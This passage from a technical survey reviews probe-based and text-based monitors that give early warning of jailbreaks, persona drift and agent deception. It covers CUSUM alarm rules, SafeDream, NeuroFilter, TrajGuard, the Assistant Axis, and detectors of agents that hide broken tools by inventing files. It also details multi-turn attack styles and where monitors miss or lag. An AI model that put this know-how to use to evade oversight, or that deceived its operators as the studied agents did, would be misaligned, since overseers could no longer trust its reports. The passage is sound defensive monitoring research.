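| MultiMax, one vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Attention weights sum to one, so enough irrelevant tokens dilute even a heavily weighted signal. MultiMax keeps the signal at any length, but it also keeps stray high scores, and longer texts contain more of them. On Gemini, some maximum-based probes flagged many long harmless inputs, while probes that took the mean missed nearly every attack in long inputs, as a later section describes. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues compute an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and take the highest.

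Stray tokens are especially harmful if the monitor can stop a reply midway, because one flag blocks the rest of the reply. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged scores over 16 tokens while training their probe. When running the probe, they switched to an exponential moving average (EMA), which requires storing only one number between tokens.

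The best method depends on how the property shows up in the text. When McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, attention and the mean did better than either kind of maximum, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Their best probe still caught only 43% of such conversations at a 1% false positive rate. A change of manner is also spread over a whole reply, so the mean should suit it. A rule violation in a single function call is closer to the ten-token signal.

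A maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens, even if nothing else changes. An agent whose replies get longer could therefore seem to be drifting, so a builder should check whether readings in harmless conversations rise with reply length.

### Comparing a turn with earlier turns

Suppose a probe for commitment gives the readings 5.1, 4.8, 4.2, 3.9, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.3 over seven turns. Harmless conversations average 5.

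A fixed threshold of 3.0 never triggers an alarm in this conversation. A threshold of 3.5 would trigger one at turn 6, but it would also flag any harmless conversation whose score dips below 3.5 for a single turn.

A second rule measures the change in score from the start of the conversation. This helps when scores differ between conversations for harmless reasons such as topic. If the alarm requires a drop of more than 1.5, it fires at turn 6, when the score is 1.7 below the first one.

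The first turn alone is a poor baseline, though. *Don't Ask* (2026) followed probe scores for four states, including wellbeing and focus, in eight models over ten turns. The wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations from turn 1 to turn 10, but by only 0.17 from turn 2 to turn 10. For focus, the change after turn 2 was no longer statistically significant. A monitor that compares every turn with turn 1 would wrongly flag this early shift as erosion. Waiting a few turns to set the baseline risks missing early drift like that in Kruthof's study. It is better to subtract from each score the average for harmless conversations at the same turn.

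Comparing the scores of neighbouring turns suits sudden breaks, but it is the least useful rule here. The drops are 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so none stands out, and they shrink while the commitment keeps weakening.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations until together they are large enough to justify an alarm. For the readings above, let

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+(5-x_t)-0.5\big),\qquad S_0=0,$$

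with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 3. Each turn adds the shortfall from 5, minus an allowance of 0.5 for ordinary variation.

| Turn | Reading $x_t$ | Added this turn | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 4.1 |

The alarm fires at turn 7, although no reading falls below 3.0. It comes one turn later than the alarm for a drop of 1.5, but it is harder to set off by accident. If the readings were 5, 5, 3.2, 5 and 5, the drop at turn 3 would trigger the 1.5 alarm, but the cumulative sum would only reach 1.3 and then shrink by 0.5 a turn.

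Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from going negative. Without it, twenty very committed turns would push the sum far below zero, and later erosion would have to cancel all of that before raising an alarm. The last turn at which the sum was zero also gives an estimate of when the change began. Here it was turn 2, so the erosion probably started at turn 3.

The allowance comes from a more general form of the method. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, adds the log-likelihood ratio at each step:

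$$Z_t=\ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}$$

Here $f_0$ is the distribution of readings before the change and $f_1$ the distribution after it. If both are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean falls from 5 to 4, then

$$Z_t=\frac{(x_t-5)^2-(x_t-4)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{(5-x_t)-0.5}{\sigma^2}.$$

The builder sets the allowance to half the fall they want to catch, so the rule in the table is designed to detect a fall of 1. A smaller allowance catches slower erosion but lets more noise accumulate.

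For a given rate of false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, but only if the readings are independent and the builder knows their distributions before and after the change. Assuming the wrong distribution can make the delay much longer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied CUSUM to the tokens of a single reply to find where a model starts making things up. A version that assumed normal distributions took 41 tokens to raise the alarm, far longer than the theoretical minimum. A small recurrent network, which learns from examples how to accumulate evidence, did much better.

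Thresholds may also fail to transfer from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed monitors on GPT-4o mini, whose activations outsiders can't read, so these were not probes. Applied unchanged to two other models, a cumulative sum detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on a different measure detected 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. The cumulative sum did poorly partly because it averaged readings over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the drift began at turn 34.

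### NeuroFilter

*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that hold private information. In the main scenario, an agent with access to a patient's records talks to an insurance agent. The first agent may discuss the policy and the latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history, which an attacker tries to extract over several turns.

The monitor reads the activation $a_t$ at the last token of each user message. The researchers call the change since the previous turn, $a_t-a_{t-1}$, the activation velocity. They fitted a linear probe with weights $w$ to these changes, and the monitor adds up its scores:

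$$C_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}w\cdot(a_k-a_{k-1})=w\cdot a_t-w\cdot a_0$$

The second equality holds because the intermediate terms cancel. Despite its name, the statistic is the change from the conversation's starting value, measured along a learned direction. As Das and Fioretto acknowledge, $C_t$ doesn't retain the path, so a conversation that moved steadily and one that jumped at the last turn get the same score if they start and end at the same points. It also lacks the reset at zero, so an early move in the safe direction can offset later erosion.

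Unlike other methods, NeuroFilter learns its direction from single-turn changes. To see whether this helps, the researchers fitted another probe to the total change since the start of the conversation. That probe made no errors on the insurance conversations but missed two attacks in a style called Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates. NeuroFilter caught all the Crescendo attacks but raised one false alarm on the insurance conversations. Das and Fioretto call this comparison preliminary.

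The monitor was trained on half of a set of 80 insurance conversations, each 20 turns long. On the other half, it detected every attack within three turns in GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. This early detection suggests that the attackers' messages differed from ordinary ones almost from the start, so the result is weak evidence about gradual erosion. The labels also describe the user's intent, so a conversation counts as an attack even if the agent would never have revealed anything. The three-turn figure therefore can't be used to calculate how much warning the monitor gives before a decisive step.

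The false positive rate is uncertain because only about 20 of the test conversations were harmless. Even if none of them had raised an alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. A comparison with other filters lists NeuroFilter's rate as 0.05%, but one false alarm in 20 conversations would already be 5%, which is probably the intended figure.

The other filters did badly. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation. A set of filters based on language models let through only 2.5% of the attacks, but it removed information that the agent needed, so no harmless task succeeded. The comparison doesn't show that the activations add anything, because neither filter is a text-only baseline trained on the same labelled conversations.

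The threshold affected how quickly the monitor detected unfamiliar attack styles. With a threshold chosen by cross-validation on the training conversations, the monitor took up to seven turns to detect all attacks in Crescendo and one other such style. With a threshold of zero, it took at most five turns, but in GPT-OSS 20B it flagged one harmless conversation for eight to ten turns instead of six.

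A harder test used mosaic attacks, which split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless. With 450 attacks and 450 harmless conversations, accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90% in six models. This is better evidence that a change over several turns can reveal what single messages don't, though this test also concerns the user's intent.

### SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured lead time directly in *SafeDream*. They studied jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, where a jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to give help it should refuse. They defined the decisive step as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers label harmful.

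Before each reply, SafeDream reads one activation from Qwen2.5-7B and reduces it to 69 numbers. Five are projections onto directions linked to refusal, and a small network learns the other 64. Another network converts them into a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A cumulative sum then adds up the log-odds of this risk, minus their average $\kappa$ in harmless conversations:

$$G_t=\max\Big(0,\;G_{t-1}+\ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}-\kappa\Big)$$

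The alarm fires when $G_t$ reaches a threshold. If $G_t$ is just below the threshold, SafeDream simulates how the conversation might continue. A small transformer, trained to predict the next state from the current state and a user message, generates eight three-turn futures with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. SafeDream continues the sum in each future and raises an early alarm if the attack futures end with a much higher average sum than the harmless ones.

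On three benchmarks, the mean lead time was 1.06 to 1.20 turns, with false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. The best competing method had a lead time of at most 0.55 turns. The next table shows results on the largest benchmark with parts of the system removed.

| Version | Mean lead (turns) | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| No simulated futures | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
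| Simulated attack futures only | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| No cumulative sum | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |

The cumulative sum delayed alarms but cut false positives by almost half. The effect of the simulations is harder to isolate. With fixed thresholds, removing them could not have added alarms, yet false positives rose, so other parts of the system must have changed as well.

The lead time depends heavily on how the decisive step is defined. If a flag from any one of the three classifiers is enough, the mean lead becomes −1.53 turns, meaning that SafeDream raised its alarm after the first flag on average. These classifiers use only text. Yan and colleagues didn't test them as a monitor, and raising an alarm on any single flag might produce many false positives. Even so, this is the most important text-only baseline for SafeDream to beat.

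When the researchers shuffled the turns to test whether order matters, AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633. The system does depend on order, but shuffled conversations also differ from anything in its training data, which could explain part of the fall. The system may also partly detect which software wrote the messages, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations to match the attacks' topics, while other software generated the attacks.

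The conversations in the largest benchmark averaged about five turns, and the cumulative sum may not work as well in longer ones. It subtracts only the harmless average, $\kappa$, so its increments average zero in a harmless conversation, and random variation will eventually carry the sum to any threshold. A builder using it for 100 turns should subtract more than $\kappa$.

### Probe trajectories over a reasoning trace

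Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) recorded a probe's reading at every token of this reasoning in seven models, to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They call this series of readings a probe trajectory. It covers only one reply, but it raises the same problems as a series of readings across turns.

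Readings from single tokens were almost useless as a series because they changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. A running mean was smooth but responded less and less as the text grew. The researchers chose a cumulative maximum, which keeps the highest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal representation. The final reading can still fall, because the probe may give some dimensions negative weight. Average AUROC was 72.0% for the last token, 91.3% for the mean and 92.5% for the maximum.

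They then trained a second classifier on the shape of the trajectory, using features such as its trend, variability and final value. Where the original probe had an AUROC below 70%, the second classifier raised it by 21.7 points on average, but it added little where the probe already worked well. Some of the gain may come from reversing the probe's sign. For example, the probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 30.7% on one dataset, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its predictions would give 69.3%, and the second classifier reached 80.2%.

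The useful features differed between tasks. The final level was the most useful for predicting harmful answers, and predictions improved as the model wrote more of its reasoning. Variability mattered most for wrong answers to maths problems, where the first 5% of the reasoning was nearly as informative as all of it. A rule tuned to one kind of failure may therefore work poorly for another.

A probe is most valuable when the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, or the reverse. In these cases, both classifiers caught only about 40% of harmful answers at a 5% false positive rate, and the trajectory gave no statistically significant advantage.

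### False alarms over a whole conversation

A rule that looks safe for one turn can fail often over a long conversation. If each harmless turn has a probability $p$ of raising an alarm, and turns are independent, the probability of at least one alarm in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a probe has a false alarm rate of 0.5% per turn and its errors are independent across turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9% over 10 turns, 39% over 100 and 92% over 500. Keeping that chance to 1% over 100 turns requires a rate of about 0.01% per turn.

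Turns in the same conversation are not independent, because they share a topic, a user and most of their text. Suppose probe readings come in blocks of ten identical turns. A 100-turn conversation then has only ten independent chances of a false alarm, and the probability of at least one falls to 4.9%, from 39% if turns were independent. The average stays at one false alarm per 200 turns, but the alarms are concentrated in fewer conversations, so a few users with unusual but harmless topics may set off the monitor repeatedly.

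Correlation between turns makes a cumulative sum produce too many false alarms if its threshold was calculated for independent turns. A harmless topic that lowers the reading for ten turns in a row looks just like erosion, because the sum adds up all ten shortfalls. Subtracting a baseline for each conversation helps if the topic stays the same, but not if it changes midway.

For either rule, setting the threshold on whole conversations is safer. The builder runs the monitor on harmless conversations, records the highest value the alarm statistic reaches in each, and picks a threshold that only the target share of conversations exceeds. With 1,000 conversations and a target of 1%, ten may exceed it. This method requires no assumption about correlation between turns, because the recorded conversations already contain it. But ten is a small count, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly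 be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and the builder should check it on conversations not used to choose the threshold.

The calibration conversations should be as long as those the probe will monitor, because a longer conversation has more chances to reach a high value. If lengths vary widely, the builder can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths, or let the threshold rise with the turn number.

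*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* controlled false alarms over whole sequences in this way. In one experiment, it set thresholds so that 5% of 2,000 randomly reordered sequences raised an alarm. The best monitor detected 6.7% of real changes, barely more than the false alarm rate. Reordering removes the correlation between neighbouring items, so recorded harmless conversations are a better basis for a threshold.

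The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. These weights suit a service where attacks are rare and interrupting ordinary users is a serious problem. If an alarm only sends the conversation to a second, more expensive check, the operator can accept many more false alarms to get earlier warnings.

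## Testing for early warning in conversations

Setting a monitor's threshold on harmless conversations limits its false alarm rate, but doesn't ensure that true alarms come early enough to act on. Showing that a monitor gives early warning therefore takes a stricter test than showing that it detects the problem.

### Marking the decisive turn and choosing comparisons

Researchers first have to mark the decisive turn in every conversation where the commitment failed. They should do this from the output alone, before looking at the probe's readings, because the result can depend heavily on which turn they mark. SafeDream's warning came about one turn early, but one and a half turns late when a flag from any single text classifier counted as a breach.

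In a test of early warning, the probe may use only activations from before the decisive reply. Yan and colleagues had SafeDream read each conversation only up to the user's latest message, so even a warning with a lead of zero comes in time to block the harmful reply, though not to consult a person. If a probe averages over the tokens of a reply, its last usable reading comes from the turn before the decisive one.

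The comparison set, like the training set, needs conversations that looked risky but stayed sound. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja et al., 2026) measured how much an easy comparison set can inflate a detector's score. The detector uses gradients instead of activations. It pairs the user's messages with a reply beginning "Sure", computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely, and compares the result with the pattern for known harmful requests. It separated 537 human-written jailbreak conversations from 183 harmless ones, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about topics such as cooking and travel, with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC was only 0.76 when the comparison set was 2,000 real conversations of similar length to the attacks, and a threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones. The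 synthetic conversations were also shorter than the attacks, which probably explains part of the difference.

A closer comparison is between attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 escalating attacks on four models and tried to predict the outcomes from text alone, without the target models' activations. They turned each message into an embedding (a vector that represents a text) and based their predictions on the conversation's path from one embedding to the next. The AUROC was 0.991, but nearly all of this came from conversation length. Failed attacks ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Even that may be slightly too high, because the data would include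 the harmful reply from any attack that succeeded at turn 6. Predictions from the first two turns still beat chance.

A probe could learn to recognise the turn number, just as these classifiers learned to recognise path length. Researchers can prevent this by comparing readings only among conversations that reached the same turn with the commitment intact.

Lead time also has to be reported with a false positive rate fixed in advance and the share of breaches that the monitor caught. Suppose every attack succeeds at turn 5, and a monitor raises an alarm at turn 1 in 8% of conversations, chosen at random. Its false positive rate is 8%, about the same as SafeDream's. Its mean lead among the attacks it flags is four turns, which looks excellent, but it misses 92% of attacks.

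### Why a probe has to beat a text-only baseline

The activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the text and the model's fixed weights, so anyone with the text and a copy of the model could in principle recover everything that a probe reads there. Activations can make this information easier to use, because the model has already processed the conversation. If an ordinary text classifier predicts the breach as well as the probe does, the operator does not need access to activations.

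*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule. A probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both always guessing the more common answer and a classifier trained on the text of the question. The text classifier uses logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words and word pairs and give less weight to those that appear in many texts. It is a weak baseline because word counts ignore most of a sentence's structure. The rule also uses the probe's peak accuracy, which overstates how well the probe works if researchers pick the best layer using the test data.

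Activation probes can struggle to do much better than even a simple text classifier. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier identified sycophantic replies with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. Activation probes improved on this by only 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. Without the text comparison, the probes' AUROC would have looked far more impressive. Both methods used finished replies, so neither result concerns early warning.

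Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, ran the comparison on a decision the model had not yet made. An assistant based on Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and chooses whether to speak or stay silent. Many of the silent examples came from ordinary dialogue, while the examples that called for speaking came from constructed scenarios, so a probe could have succeeded by telling the two sources apart. Mendi and Bent therefore compared examples within the same family of scenarios.

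On short reconstructed conversations, a probe for the model's eventual decision had an AUROC of 0.664 before the model started to reason, compared with 0.631 for a TF-IDF classifier on the conversation text. The difference is well within the uncertainty. The probe stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. The TF-IDF score is not a fair comparison for that last result, because the classifier was not given the reasoning, which may have stated the decision by then. On complete conversations, the probe had a modest advantage over TF-IDF before the reasoning began.

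They also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. For this version, the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt and the text classifier scored 0.621, so activations can contain a decision that word counts miss. But the decision was the next token, so the model's output probabilities would have given equally early warning.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how far ahead such an advantage extends in storytelling. Four models wrote 500 stories each, and another model divided the stories into 23,355 events. At the end of each event, a probe predicted whether later events would change a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The text-only predictors used a separate model's embeddings of the same text, cut off at the same character. The table gives average precision for the next event, averaged over the three kinds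 of change. Average precision measures how well a predictor ranks events with a given kind of change above those without it.

| Model | Constant guess | Better text predictor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The text predictor alone achieved between 57% and 81% of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. The probes beat a constant guess for at least four events ahead, but they reliably beat both text predictors only for the next event. The clear advantage of using activations is therefore one event of warning, not the four suggested by the comparison with a constant guess. Jung and colleagues note that stronger text predictors remain untested.

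Text-only monitors can also give considerable warning themselves. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, built one called RECAST, which embeds each turn, retrieves the earlier turns most relevant to it and estimates how soon a safety failure will come:

$$\pi_t(h)=P(t^*-t=h\mid\text{text up to turn }t)$$

Here $t^*$ is the turn of the failure and $h$ is the number of turns until then. The dataset had 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful. The researchers matched the two halves in length and made difficult harmless examples by turning risky messages into discussions of safety. RECAST predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. SafeDream detected a similar share of attacks on its largest benchmark, about half as far ahead and with fewer false alarms. We can't rank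 the two systems by these figures because they were tested on different conversations, but the results are evidence against the idea that a text classifier can detect harm only after it has happened.

The five text classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared with SafeDream seem to support that idea, since on average each of the five raised its alarm after the decisive turn. But they were general-purpose guards that judged each turn separately and hadn't been trained on the benchmark conversations. SafeDream had the training data, the history and the activations, so the comparison can't show which of these produced its lead. A fair baseline would train on the same labelled conversations, read everything up to the same cut-off, and combine evidence across turns by the same rule.

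### How the Assistant Axis is built

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B along a single direction through thousands of simulated conversations. A model's position along this direction measures how close it is to its default persona.

The researchers started with 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A language model judged whether each reply took on the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded those that did not take it on at all. They averaged the activations over all tokens of the remaining replies, separately for full and partial role-play, to get vectors for each role. They also collected 1,200 replies from the model acting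 as itself.

Principal component analysis showed how the role vectors differ. In all three models, the main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and evaluator, and the default assistant lay near the second end. To get a direction that would be comparable across models, Lu and colleagues then took a difference of means:

$$a=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac1R\sum_{k=1}^{R}\bar h_k$$

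Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the mean activation of the default assistant, and $\bar h_k$ is the vector of the $k$th of $R$ fully played roles. The equation defines the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its default persona.

Shifting a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and some invented a birthplace and years of work experience. The axis also seems to build on something the models had before assistant training. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, described themselves more often as therapists or consultants when the researchers pushed them towards the assistant end.

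### Drift over fifteen turns

Lu and colleagues had language models play the user to test whether other models leave the default persona without a deliberate attack. They chose four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics apiece, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran the full set with each of Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, so that one simulator's quirks wouldn't skew the results. The model under test had no system prompt.

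For each turn, they averaged the activations in the replies across conversations and projected the averages onto the axis. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, the models moved much further away. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users.

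Low projections followed messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked what its experiences were like, disclosed emotional distress or requested a particular literary voice. High projections followed requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the projection of a model's reply depends mostly on the latest user message, not on where the model was before. They computed an embedding of each user message with a small separate model and used it to predict the projection of the reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but only 10% of the variance in its change from the previous reply. The steady drift that Anthropic's summary of the work describes in therapy and philosophy conversations may therefore not reflect a state that builds up inside the model.

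A model with no memory of its earlier position could produce just this pattern. Suppose the projection is the effect of the latest message plus independent noise. Let the message explain a share $R^2$ of the projection's variance, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the effects of neighbouring messages. The latest message then explains this share of the variance in the change:

$$R^2_{\text{change}}=\frac{R^2(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-\rho R^2)}$$

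With $R^2=0.65$ and $\rho=0.5$, the result is 0.12, close to the observed 0.10. The average projection would still fall over a conversation if the user's messages became more emotional or philosophical.

This is evidence against a slowly accumulating internal state, but doesn't rule it out. When users push in the same direction at every turn, the latest message can also carry information about the earlier pushes. The four kinds of conversation also differ greatly in their projections, so an embedding could explain much of the variance just by separating coding from therapy. A more direct test would give a model the same final message after long and short histories and compare the projections.

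Much of this signal is available from the text of one message, so an operator could estimate a good part of the projection with a small embedding model and no access to activations. A cumulative sum of the readings over many turns might mostly measure how long the user has stayed on an emotional topic.

### Does a low projection predict harm?

A change of persona matters to an operator mainly if harmful behaviour follows. Lu and colleagues tested this in two-turn conversations. They combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests in separate runs. Harmful replies at the second turn were more common when the first turn's projection was further from the assistant end ($r=0.39$ to $0.52$), and very rare when it was near that end.

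The projection accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the squares of these correlations). Part of the rest depends on which role the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Anyone who read the role prompt could have predicted that, and a text classifier might well have predicted harm better than the projection did. The experiment also involves no gradual drift, because a visible instruction sets the role from the start.

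The paper's case studies are closer to the conversations a turn-by-turn monitor would check. In one, a simulated user in distress grows attached to Llama, the projection slowly falls, and Llama eventually encourages the user's suicidal thoughts. In another, Qwen plays an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its projection drops at once, but a series of ordinary how-to questions brings it back into the assistant's range. Qwen then refuses the next harmful request in half of the runs. This recovery again suggests recent messages matter more than accumulated drift.

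These cases show that a falling projection and worsening replies can occur together, but the researchers chose them as illustrations. An operator would need to know how often the projection falls as far when nothing goes wrong. The average projection fell in therapy-like conversations, so an alarm with a fixed threshold could go off for many distressed users whom the model was treating well. Neither the drift curves nor the case studies identify a decisive turn or give a false positive rate or lead time. They are good evidence for monitoring the axis and for activation capping as a remedy, but they don't show that a falling projection gives early warning of worse replies. The models tested were also much less capable than frontier models and answered without a reasoning stage.

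### Early warning within a single reply

A monitor can also look for warning signs while the model is writing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often resemble those for harmless prompts, then move towards those for harmful ones as the model replies. This shift happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

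TrajGuard uses 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to map the two regions in eight layers. For each new token, it computes

$$r_t=d_{\text{harmless}}(h_t)-d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t),$$

where each $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from a group's centre relative to the group's spread. The score rises as the activation approaches the harmful region. The system averages it over eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, combines the layers and applies a moving average. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model (by default the same one that is writing the reply) judges the prompt and the text so far. A verdict of "unsafe" ends the reply. Otherwise the risk score resets and writing continues.

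Across 12 kinds of attack on four older models, TrajGuard cut the success rate from about 65% with no defence to about 5%. It usually stopped a reply after 18 to 33 tokens, though it took about 86 for the kind of attack it was slowest to detect. Stopping this early withholds most of a harmful answer, but if the service shows text as the model writes it, the user will already have seen a sentence or more.

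The activations alone were not very selective. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, they triggered the judge an average of 0.47 times per question, and without the judge the false positive rate was 18.4%. The judge also limits what the timing can show, because it reads only text. Whenever TrajGuard stopped a reply, the prompt and the words written so far were already enough for the judge to recognise the problem.

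Two comparisons show what the activations add. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier that checked only the prompt, let through about 8% of attacks. TrajGuard let through only slightly fewer, but it wrongly blocked far fewer sensitive questions. On Vicuna-7B, it raised the rate of wrongly blocked questions by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues also tried running the judge on the text every 40 tokens without monitoring activations. The false positive rate was the same as for the full system, but the added delay rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds per reply. They didn't report how many attacks this text-only version caught, so the clearest benefit of the activations is that the system can use them to decide when to run a slower check.

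## Testing for early warning in agents that use tools

A monitor has more chances to catch a problem in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent may take dozens of steps on one task. When an agent breaks a commitment, the breach is often a single action that appears in the log. Early warning also matters more for agents, because an operator can withhold a chatbot's bad reply but often can't reverse a payment an agent has made.

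### Predicting a false report several steps ahead

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tested early warning directly. They gave an agent running on Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete honestly, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Nobody told the agent to deceive. It could report the problem or hide it, such as by inventing the missing file. The decisive step in each run, honest or deceptive, was the first one that revealed which it would do. The researchers used 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, and half of each set were deceptive.

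Their detector uses activations only from steps before the decisive one. It averages them over the tokens the agent wrote in each step and then over the steps, separately for every layer. Call the result $G$. A learned function $k$ measures how similar two such averages are, and the researchers trained it to separate the honest group from the deceptive group as reliably as possible. They score a new run by how much further it lies from the honest group than from the deceptive one, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. The score simplifies to

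$$s(G)=2\left[\frac{1}{n_D}\sum_{j}k(G,D_j)-\frac{1}{n_H}\sum_{i}k(G,H_i)\right]+c,$$

where the $D_j$ are the $n_D$ deceptive training runs, the $H_i$ are the $n_H$ honest ones, and $c$ is the same for every new run. A run scores high if it resembles the deceptive training runs more than the honest ones.

The detector reached an AUROC of 89.4% when it had all the earlier steps. Li and colleagues then removed the latest steps to see how far ahead it could predict the outcome. The first row below gives the AUROC (in percent) of a detector trained separately for each distance. The second row gives the AUROC of the detector trained on all earlier steps, applied without retraining.

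| Latest steps removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors | 89.4 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 90.4 |
| One fixed detector | 89.4 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 88.2 | 89.9 |

The columns probably don't compare the same runs, which could explain why the outcome appears as predictable seven steps earlier as it is just before the decisive step. A run needs at least eight steps before its decisive step to have any left after losing seven. Two of the five kinds of task involve several stages and produce longer runs, so these tasks probably dominate the last column.

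The fixed detector's scores support this suspicion. All eight detectors scored highest with seven steps removed, whichever distance they were trained for. Removing information shouldn't make an outcome easier to predict, unless the later steps are mostly noise. More likely, honest and deceptive runs are easier to tell apart among the long runs. Li and colleagues don't report how many runs each column contains. They could settle the question by recomputing the whole table using only runs with at least eight earlier steps.

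### Counting from the start of the task

The more realistic test counts forward from the start of the task, because an operator can't count back from a decisive step that hasn't happened yet. Li and colleagues applied the same eight detectors, unchanged, to the first step of each run, then to the first two, and so on. Mean AUROC rose from 51.2% after one step to 80.0% after ten. Individual detectors ranged from 74.4% to 85.3% after ten steps.

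Li and colleagues interpret the rise as a signal that builds up while the agent works. They may be right, but the agent's situation also becomes clearer over the same steps. The agent may not have encountered the broken tool or missing file at the first step, but by the tenth the transcript may show several attempted workarounds. The detectors were also trained mostly on averages over several steps, so a single step could differ from their training data. Finally, runs that reach their decisive step early drop out as the step count rises, which again changes the mix of tasks.

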